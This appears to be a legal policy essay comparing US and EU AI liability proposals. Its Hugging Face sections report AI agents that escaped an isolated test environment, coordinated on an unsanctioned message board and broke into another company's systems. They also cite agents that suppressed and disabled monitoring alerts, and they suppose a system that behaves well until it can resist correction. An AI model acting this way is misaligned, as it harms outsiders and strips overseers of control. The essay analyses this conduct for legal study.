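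The definition of "design" matters more for safety duties. It includes the choice of training data, testing, auditing, fine-tuning, and unexpected abilities that appear in the system. A developer that rushed its safety tests, as the Raines accuse OpenAI of doing, could therefore be liable for careless design, but only to someone harmed by the failure.

On each of the four grounds of liability, the person suing must show that the developer's failure or the defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct one. They must prove that their claim is more likely true than not.

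| Ground | What else the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design |
| Inadequate warning | The developer did not take reasonable care over warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen |
| Broken promise | The system did not match a specific statement the developer had made about it |
| Dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer was |

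The last ground covers misuse the developer could reasonably have foreseen, which would weaken OpenAI's defence that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. The promise ground might apply to some safety frameworks. For example, if a developer falsely announced that a model had passed a named test, a person harmed by the weakness the test would have revealed could sue over the false statement.

The list of harms covers death, physical injury, emotional distress, property damage, and financial or reputational loss. The injured person does not have to be a user. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) described in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, focuses mainly on harm to non-users.

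Under Durbin and Hawley's bill, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design must identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". This requirement protects defendants, which is less surprising given that Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces some of the bill's wording to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators.

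The rule on alternative designs refers to the careless design ground but uses the language of the dangerous defect ground. Courts would therefore have to decide whether a plaintiff who relies on strict liability must also show an alternative design.

If an AI system violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, the court must treat the system as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. Compliance counts in the developer's favour but does not defeat the claim. The rule on violations would largely settle the dispute over negligence per se, since a plaintiff could use a violation to show a defect even if she could not enforce the statute herself.

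A companion chatbot with no suicide protocol would be defective with respect to suicide risk. It is less clear whether a product would be defective if its developer broke its own SB 53 framework, because the clause applies when a product does not comply with a law, while SB 53 places its duties on companies. Even if a court treated the breach as the product's noncompliance, that would establish a defect only for catastrophic risks, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that the defect caused her injury.

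**The inference of defect.** A jury may conclude that a defect caused the harm without identifying the defect, if such incidents ordinarily result from a defect and this one was not solely the result of other causes. A photographer whose AI agent deleted her whole archive when asked to rename some files could rely on this rule without knowing anything about the model's training. The rule would help the parents of a teenager who died by suicide much less, because suicide has many causes and does not ordinarily result from a defective product. The jury is also free to reject the inference.

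**Contract terms.** The bill would void terms that waive a right, rule out "any forum or procedure", or unreasonably limit liability. It covers both terms of service and contracts with businesses that use the developer's system. Its sponsors presumably meant this to cover arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, but the bill never uses the word "arbitration". The Supreme Court lets another federal law override the federal arbitration statute only where Congress has clearly said so. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), it enforced an arbitration clause even though the consumer law at issue voided waivers of rights. The phrase about forums makes this bill clearer than that law, but a developer would certainly litigate whether it is clear enough. Adding the word "arbitration" to the bill would remove that risk.

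Under the bill, the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. Only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties, and the bill does not set an amount. Individuals could obtain damages, an injunction and lawyers' fees. The bill does not list advocacy groups or companies among those who could sue, even though the title of its main section refers to harm to a "business".

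The bill sets no fixed damages, so it would do little for people who suffered small losses unless they could sue as a class. Someone who had not yet been harmed would have no claim over a missing safety report.

**Insolvent developers.** If a developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the claimant can recover from a "deployer", someone who uses or operates the system. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer can pay and is already in the case, the court must dismiss the claim against a deployer that did nothing wrong. Letting claimants recover from deployers addresses part of the judgment-proof problem, but it moves the loss to whoever built a business on the failed company's model. It would not have helped families with claims against Character.AI, which both developed and operated its chatbots.

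Claimants would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would not start until they turned 18. The act would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even over earlier injuries, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

According to BillTrack50 (2025), the bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Unlike this bill, other proposals in Congress would limit state AI laws. The Great American AI Act draft would suspend some of them for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws.

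### New Jersey's strict liability bill

New Jersey's A5607 would go further than the AI LEAD Act but cover fewer products. Three members of the state Assembly introduced it on October 5, 2026. It covers chatbots generally, including ChatGPT, Claude and customer service bots, and applies to both their developers and the businesses that distribute them. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that a provider would have to ensure that its chatbot does not injure a user, and could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care.

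The bill follows EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model that the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote with two other advocacy groups. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) has similar wording and makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user". Read literally, this does not require a defect, so a provider might be liable if its chatbot gave accurate information to someone who reacted badly to it. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would require proof that something was wrong with the system. Courts could still require a defect under the Illinois bill by reading in the usual rules of product liability, since the bill says it treats chatbots like other products.

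A New Jersey bill would let injured users sue for actual damages, lawyers' fees and court costs. It would also restrict the use of chat logs for advertising and profiling, and ban providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice. Each violation of these rules could bring a $5,000 civil penalty.

An Assembly committee approved A5607 on October 19 by five votes to one, with one abstention or absence, and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, where it remained in mid-November. The Illinois bill has not advanced since March 2026, when the House returned it to its Rules Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026).

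### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's 1985 product liability directive made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it did not clearly cover software. The revised directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its preamble specifically includes AI systems. Free, open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt.

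Under the directive, a person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work, but not for purely financial loss or damage to reputation, both of which the AI LEAD Act would cover. There are no punitive or fixed damages, and the directive does not provide for injunctions, so a developer that loses must pay compensation but can leave the product as it is. Developers cannot limit their liability by contract.

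A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after its release. A developer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply a necessary security update.

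The directive helps claimants mainly with evidence. Most European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, so that the developer cannot just hand over millions of unexplained log entries.

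The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court has to presume a defect if any of the following is true:

- The developer does not disclose the evidence the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove that defence.

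A chatbot developer's best argument is probably that the directive does not treat information as a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a reader was hurt after a newspaper column advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's advice. The injured person could answer that the defect is in the software that produced the advice, and that the directive expressly covers software. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this question for AI.

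The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose harm the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as a qualified applicant rejected by a discriminatory hiring system, still have to rely mainly on national law to prove fault. EU discrimination law can help with the burden of proof in discrimination cases.

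Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the revised directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 product liability statute. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The old rules continue to apply to products already on the market. For a service like ChatGPT, courts may therefore have to decide whether a new model or a major update counts as a new product.

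### One claim under three sets of rules

Suppose a woman who takes two blood pressure medicines asks a chatbot whether she can add a daily anti-inflammatory painkiller. The combination can damage the kidneys, but the chatbot tells her it is safe. She takes all three for a month and suffers permanent kidney damage. She has the chat log but does not know that, in the developer's own tests, the model missed 6% of dangerous drug combinations, up from 2% for the previous version.

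**Getting into court.** The woman accepted terms of service that require arbitration and describe the chatbot's answers as no substitute for medical advice. Under ordinary American negligence law, the developer could probably force her into arbitration. The AI LEAD Act would give her a good argument that the arbitration clause is void. In the EU, consumer law usually makes such clauses unenforceable, and the directive prevents the developer from limiting its liability through its terms.

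**Obtaining the test results.** The chat log should be enough to get an American suit past a motion to dismiss, whether she sues for negligence or under the AI LEAD Act. Discovery would then give her wider access to the developer's files than a European court would, but the developer can make it slow and expensive, and the AI LEAD Act does not change that. Under the EU directive, she would get fewer documents but pay less to get them. The developer would also risk more by withholding the test results, because the court would then presume a defect. American judges can also punish a party that hides evidence, as Judge Donato did in the case against Google, but they have more discretion over whether and how to do so.

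**Proving fault or a defect.** In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that a careful developer would not have released the new version, so she needs the test results and probably managers' emails about them. Under the AI LEAD Act, she could argue that the model was dangerously defective, however careful the managers were. The developer would reply that every model makes mistakes and that one wrong answer does not prove a defect. To be safe, she would offer an alternative design, such as checking answers against a standard database of drug interactions. Under the directive, she would argue that people are entitled to expect better from a chatbot advertised as good at health questions. If the court found that technical complexity made a defect too difficult for her to prove, she would have to show only that one was likely.

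**Proving the cause.** The developer might argue that high blood pressure had already damaged her kidneys, or that she would have taken the painkiller whatever the chatbot told her. In a negligence case, she has to disprove both. The AI LEAD Act leaves that burden with her, though the jury might infer that a defect caused the damage. The EU directive helps her most at this stage. Kidney damage is a typical result of failing to catch this drug combination, so once she had proved the defect, the developer would have to show that something else caused the damage.

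The invented figures below show how the rules on legal costs change the decision to sue. In both American cases, the plaintiff's lawyers take 40% of the damages. I make no assumption about her chance of winning.

| | Negligence law | AI LEAD Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages if she wins | $2 million | $2 million | €500,000 |
| Cost of her side of the case | $1 million | $700,000 | €150,000 |
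| Who pays that cost if she wins | Her lawyers, from their 40% | The developer | The developer |
| What she owes the developer if she loses | Usually little | Usually little | €100,000 |
| Chance of winning needed to break even | Not possible | 47% | 33% |

Under negligence law, her lawyers would lose money even if they were certain to win, because their 40% of the damages, $800,000, would not cover the cost of the case. The AI LEAD Act makes the case cheaper, because she does not have to prove carelessness, and it adds a fee award of $700,000. If her lawyers could keep both the award and their 40%, they would receive $1.5 million for winning. If they could keep only the larger of the two, they would need an 88% chance of winning, and few lawyers would take the case.

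The European claim needs the lowest chance of winning to break even, but the woman carries the risk herself. Losing would cost her €250,000, because most EU countries make the losing side pay the winner's costs, and many restrict contingency fees. She would need legal insurance, a company that funds lawsuits for a share of the proceeds, or a consumer organisation willing to sue for a group of victims under a 2020 EU directive. The EU rules therefore do more than the AI LEAD Act to offset the developer's advantage in information, but less to offset its advantage in money.

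### Small developers, mass claims and cautious chatbots

None of these liability rules has a size threshold like SB 53's $500 million in revenue. A start-up with $2 million in annual revenue could fail after spending $1 million to defend one claim, even if it won. The AI LEAD Act could also hurt small businesses that merely use AI, because they might have to pay for an insolvent developer's mistakes. Its definition of a deployer even includes people who use a system for their own purposes.

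Durbin and Hawley argue in the bill's findings that unpredictable liability already endangers small businesses, and that a federal standard would give developers certainty. The second point is weak because the bill lets every state add stricter rules. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that the bill does not prescribe steps companies must take. This spares small developers the cost of audits and reports, but leaves them to guess what a court will later consider reasonable.

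Opponents also expect many claims. A critic of the New Jersey bill warned of "outsized litigation exposure" from statutory damages, according to a Gadget Review article excerpted in EPIC's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*. Fixed sums per violation can add up to enormous totals, as the Illinois biometric law shows. But Giella describes the $5,000 as a civil penalty and says that users would sue for their actual damages. If that is right, a class of uninjured users would have little to sue for under the bill.

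The AI LEAD Act does not set fixed damages, but it covers financial and reputational harm. Anyone who lost money on a chatbot's investment tip, or about whom a chatbot said something false, could try to sue. The EU avoided such claims by excluding both kinds of harm. Congress could limit the number of claims in the same way without affecting people who suffer physical injuries.

Hawley argues that AI should not get special treatment. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, he compared it to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the manufacturer. The bill's supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Both would gain from more lawsuits, but they know better than most how often injured people have to give up their claims for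 lack of money.

The trade association NetChoice, whose members include large technology companies, opposes treating AI systems as products. In testimony against the Illinois bill, NetChoice (2026) argued that strict liability would hold back legitimate innovation, and that existing fraud and negligence laws already punish bad actors without penalising responsible developers. The families' experience with causation, arbitration and legal costs suggests that negligence law reaches fewer bad actors than NetChoice implies.

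NetChoice's concern about innovation is more serious where a law holds developers liable without requiring a defect. Suppose a chatbot's medical answers prevent 50 injuries for every one they cause, and each injury costs $100,000. The answers prevent $5 million in harm for every $100,000 they cause. A developer that had to pay for the one injury, and earned nothing from the 50 it prevented, might well stop the chatbot from answering medical questions. A rule that bases liability on whether a safer design was available, as the AI LEAD Act does for at least some claims, gives the developer a reason to improve the answers instead.

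Durbin told companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly", and the sponsors present liability as an incentive to build safer products. But companies can also respond by withdrawing products. Under Adam's Law, an operator that identifies and excludes children avoids most of the new duties, so some companies will probably follow Character.AI and bar teenagers from open-ended chats. That might protect some teenagers, but it would keep others from a useful tool.

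Ross Barnes, who runs an AI consulting firm, told Giella that if one state treated chatbots as products, companies would build to the strictest standard "rather than run fifty versions". But Meta responded to biometric lawsuits by switching off some camera filters only in Illinois and Texas. A chatbot developer could likewise block medical questions in New Jersey and keep answering them in New York.

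## Harm to outsiders and catastrophic harm: the bills after the Hugging Face attack

The patient in the last example chose to use a chatbot and accepted its terms of service. Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had done neither with the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. It was an outsider, like a pedestrian hit by a car. Most of the people hurt in a catastrophe involving AI would be outsiders too.

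### The attack and California's suit

OpenAI was testing the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The independent evaluator METR reported that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 carried out the attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

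No lawsuit or settlement by Hugging Face or the owners of those datasets seems to have become public by early December 2026. The two companies work in the same industry and could well have settled privately.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He accuses them of breaking the state's unfair competition law and creating a public nuisance. Neither claim depends on SB 53. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Xinhua reports that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

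The complaint also cites OpenAI's reports, including one from October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply may persuade people that the suit is unfair, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

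The state wants restitution, the profits from OpenAI's practices, a court order changing those practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But in deception cases, California courts have counted violations by the number of people deceived. If five million Californians were misled, the maximum would be $12.5 billion per defendant.

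Hugging Face would probably receive none of this money, because restitution returns what a defendant took from people, and OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face. The suit could still help a private plaintiff, because an admission that agents had escaped more than 80 times would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger.

Fifteen states have also demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

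### Why the victim's own claim is difficult

Hugging Face has no contract with OpenAI, so it would not face the usual arbitration defence. But it also has no contractual promise to enforce, so it would have to rely on tort law or a statute.

Negligence law generally does not compensate a stranger for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income when a huge gas leak drove away their customers, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. A hacked company's losses are also mostly financial, since it pays investigators, takes engineers off other work and may lose customers. To recover them, it would have to persuade the court that the intruders had damaged its property, or that its relationship with the developer justified an exception.

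An older tort, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone's belongings, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court held that a former employee who had sent mass emails to Intel's staff was not liable, because the messages had not damaged or impaired the company's computers. Agents that break into servers and force the owner to rebuild them give the owner a stronger claim than unwanted email does. However, the tort requires intentional interference, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to access Hugging Face's systems.

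Intent is also the main problem with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. The act creates crimes but also lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue for compensation. The Justice Department says prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he would not look to the current law for a charge over such attacks, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

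If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face while doing the company's work, OpenAI would probably be liable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that if the published reports on the attack said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But an agent is not a legal person, so there is no wrongdoer whose intent a court can attribute to the company. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that an AI agent can't violate the hacking law, though whoever uses one might.

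Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, told Johnson that this defence weakens with each attack. The first company whose agents hacked someone could say that it had no idea they would, but after several attacks, Kajunju argued, a developer that runs the same kind of test knows what may follow. Courts would still have to accept that knowing of a risk is the same as knowing about a particular break-in, which is a considerable step in a criminal case.

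### The September hearing

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley argued that an agent is a product, and that if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it recklessly should be responsible. Sam Altman declined an invitation to attend. An OpenAI spokesperson said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

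Ohm said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already hold developers to account in civil cases. He also saw a place for criminal law, but warned that having to prove intent could limit its use, because legislators wrote that standard for humans. He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

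Other witnesses wanted rules that apply before an attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked for mandatory evaluations during a model's development and internal use, and for companies to preserve the written reasoning that agents produce. That record would also be valuable evidence in a private suit, as chat logs are for the families suing over chatbot deaths.

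Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more worried about falling behind China. Joni Ernst said the country had to keep innovating, and Rick Scott said it had to stay competitive. The day before, President Trump had announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that voluntary commitments were not enough.

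The administration does not oppose liability, however. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The legal experts Eastland cites doubt that current law is strong enough, and note that few precedents settle how careful a developer must be or whether the developer or the user should pay. Relying on existing law therefore means waiting for courts to settle those questions, probably over years of appeals.

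### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing. It would amend the hacking law so that prosecutors and victims no longer have to find a human who intended the break-in. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report in Chinese, describes separate tests for the two kinds of company involved.

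| | Operator, who runs the agent | Developer, who built it |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers liability | Knowing that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| What the company must have known | The risk from this agent | That the agent could hack, or facts from which it should have known |
| Consequence | Criminal and civil liability | Criminal and civil liability |

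The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also bring cases against operators and developers. Murphy said that executives might even face prison.

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a future victim of a similar accident could use either test. The developer's test would be easier to meet, because it resembles ordinary negligence and a company that sells agents as cybersecurity tools could hardly deny knowing that they can hack. That test sets a low threshold for a criminal offence, and Congress may well raise it for prosecutions while keeping it for civil claims.

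If the bill relies on the hacking law's existing civil remedy, a victim could recover compensation but not lawyers' fees. A company like Hugging Face can pay its own lawyers. But if an agent deleted a dentist's patient records, the dentist might lose $50,000, and a lawyer's 40% contingency fee would not pay for an expert on how the agent behaved. Letting winning plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees would make the bill much more useful to small victims. The bill would probably not cover the July attack, which happened before the bill was introduced.

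Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. Wu says it is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and to make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat presented a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day. The CLAIM Act would overlap with the AI LEAD Act, which also covers non-users. Congress had not enacted the CLAIM Act, the AI LEAD Act or the Hawley–Murphy bill by early December.

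### When the harm is larger than the company

These bills would make it easier for an outsider to win. They would do much less about an accident so large that the developer could not pay for it. Suppose that a developer worth $300 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion a year.

The developer can lose only what it has, so the most it can expect to pay is

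$300 billion × 1/1,000 = $300 million a year.

A safety programme that removed the risk completely for $400 million a year would save the public two and a half times its cost but leave the developer $100 million a year worse off. The victims would receive at most 30 cents for each dollar of harm. If they had a 30% chance of proving their case, the developer's expected payment would fall to $90 million, or 9% of the harm.

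Lawsuits might add even less to the developer's incentive than these figures suggest, because such an accident would probably ruin the company before any court ruled. If customers and investors fled and its value dropped to $50 billion, plaintiffs could take no more than that. The developer would want to avoid losing the other $250 billion even if no one could sue it. Liability would then account for only $50 million of its $300 million expected annual loss.

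An executive who stays for five and a half years has only about a 1-in-180 chance of being there when the accident happens.

It is also unclear whether the developer would lose in court. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey concluded that existing tort law already exposes careless developers to substantial liability. They also concluded that developers may greatly increase their exposure if they do not follow the industry's leading safety practices, such as thorough testing and safeguards against misuse. They were much less sure about cases where a third party misuses a model, which they expected states might treat very differently.

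That uncertainty matters because some of the worst scenarios involve misuse. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. The survivors would have to convince a court that the safeguards the developer left out were meant to prevent such an attack. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos described a smaller case in which an AI model had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. If a rogue AI agent caused the harm, there would be no human criminal to blame, so the developer would find it harder to deny that it was the cause.

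### Gabriel Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil has the most developed plan for closing the gap between what a catastrophe would cost and what a developer could pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the idea that a developer should pay for a risk while it still can, since nobody can collect after a large enough disaster. Weil would have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, in amounts that reflect the part of the catastrophic risk for which the developer could never pay. He would also make developers strictly liable by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite.

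The Hugging Face attack is the kind of case he has in mind. The agents did limited damage, but they escaped a test environment and acted together against their developer's wishes. A more capable system that did the same could do enormous harm.

In the trillion-dollar example, the developer expects to pay $300 million a year for a $1 billion risk, which leaves $700 million uncovered. Suppose the same carelessness also causes two smaller accidents a year, each doing $10 million of harm, and the victims always sue and win. Punitive damages of $350 million in each case would cover the gap, but the correct award depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophe.

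| Annual chance of the $1 trillion accident | Expected harm per year | Most the developer can expect to pay for it | Punitive damages needed in each small case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $3 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $300 million | $350 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $30 million | $35 million |

The plan would also solve the problem of paying for the suit. A lawyer who takes 40% of the recovery and has a 30% chance of winning has an expected fee of $1.2 million on a $10 million claim. Adding $350 million in punitive damages raises the expected fee to $43.2 million, enough to fund extensive discovery and expert testing.

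The most practical objection is that a jury would have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and specialists disagree about it by far more than the hundredfold range in the table. A developer that faced a $3.5 billion award when the right figure was $35 million might stop doing useful work. An award of $35 million when the right figure was $3.5 billion would leave most of the risk unpaid for.

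Constitutional limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that these damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A $350 million award for a $10 million injury is 35 times the compensation. If courts limited the developer's punitive damages to nine times the compensation, it would pay $180 million a year in punitive damages for the two small accidents. With the $300 million it expects to pay for the catastrophe, the total would be $480 million, less than half of the risk.

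The Supreme Court has allowed juries to consider potential as well as actual harm when setting punitive damages. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it limited this to potential harm to the plaintiff, and it barred juries from punishing a company directly for injuries to people outside the case. The punitive damages Weil proposes would be based almost entirely on risks to other people. A legislature could reduce this problem by replacing them with a fixed civil penalty, paid to the state, for imposing a catastrophic risk, though someone would still have to estimate the risk.

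Most states, including California, also require more than carelessness before a jury can award punitive damages. Weil wants courts or legislators to drop such requirements for AI, but judges are unlikely to do that on their own.

The plan depends on small accidents that share a cause with the large one. Escaped agents may cause such accidents, but a model that could help make a biological weapon might show no sign of the danger in everyday use. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would cause no early accidents. If each small accident could cost $350 million, companies would also have a strong reason to hide them. California already alleges that OpenAI disclosed about a third of its incidents when far less money was at stake. The plan would therefore need reporting duties with serious penalties, and protection for employees who notice missing reports.

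**Compulsory insurance.** Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. If insurers charge more for dangerous models, developers pay for the risk before any accident. If the $300 billion developer had to buy $200 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the premium would be at least $200 million a year. At that minimum, its expected cost for the catastrophe would rise from $300 million to $500 million, and the punitive damages needed in each small case would fall from $350 million to $250 million.

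A developer might not find an insurer willing to sell it that much coverage. The insurance broker Aon has put the capital of the world's reinsurers at a little over $700 billion, which must also cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers also set prices using records of past losses, which do not exist for AI catastrophes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies.

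The United States does something similar with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, bringing the total to around $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the act also caps the industry's liability at that total, so victims or taxpayers bear any further losses. Frontier AI developers could form a similar pool, but with only a handful of members it would be small compared with a trillion-dollar loss.

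### Protection from liability in return for safety steps

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls ordinary tort liability a "stick", and immunity in return for outside audits and transparency a "carrot". In principle, a company that can't be sued over what it reveals has less reason to hide it. The best-known versions differ in what they require of developers and how much protection they offer.

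| Proposal | What the developer must do | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball's private governance plan (2025) | Obtain certification from a private body that the government has authorised | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse | Policy paper |
| California SB 813 (2025) | Obtain certification from a private body that the state has approved | In early versions, a defence against injury and property damage claims | Stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025 |
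| Federal RISE Act (2025) | Publish documentation on the model's design, limits and instructions, and keep it current | Immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the model, unless the developer was reckless or worse | Not enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Publish safety and transparency reports | Protection from liability for very large harms, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly | Not enacted |

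In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, argues that under tort law, judges and juries with little technical knowledge make AI policy through scattered verdicts. He also argues that holding developers responsible for what their customers do could lead developers to restrict useful models. Under his plan, competing private bodies could hire specialists and update their standards faster than an agency could. The government would oversee these bodies and could withdraw their authority.

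State senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813 along similar lines. Its supporters, including the non-profit Fathom, saw it as a way to get expert oversight that the state could not provide. The main risk in both plans is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier, as banks once shopped among credit rating agencies for good ratings on mortgage securities. Supervising the certifiers could reduce this risk, but it requires the expertise that the government is presumed to lack.

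Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. She argues that a doctor who uses an AI tool is still responsible for the diagnosis, and can judge the tool properly only if the developer reveals how it works. The bill is the narrowest of the four proposals. It would not affect a teenager talking to ChatGPT or a company hacked by AI agents, and an injured patient could still sue the doctor.

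The Illinois bill was the broadest. *WIRED* reported in April 2026 that it covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also argued for consistent rules across the country. Anthropic opposed the bill. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which left existing rights to sue intact.

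SB 3444 would have removed liability where Weil wants to increase it. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer's expected payment would drop from $300 million a year to almost nothing unless the victims could prove recklessness. The bill's supporters could answer that the public would not lose much, because the threat of lawsuits covers less than a third of the risk. If the required steps halved the chance of the accident, they would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, which is more than the developer's expected liability.

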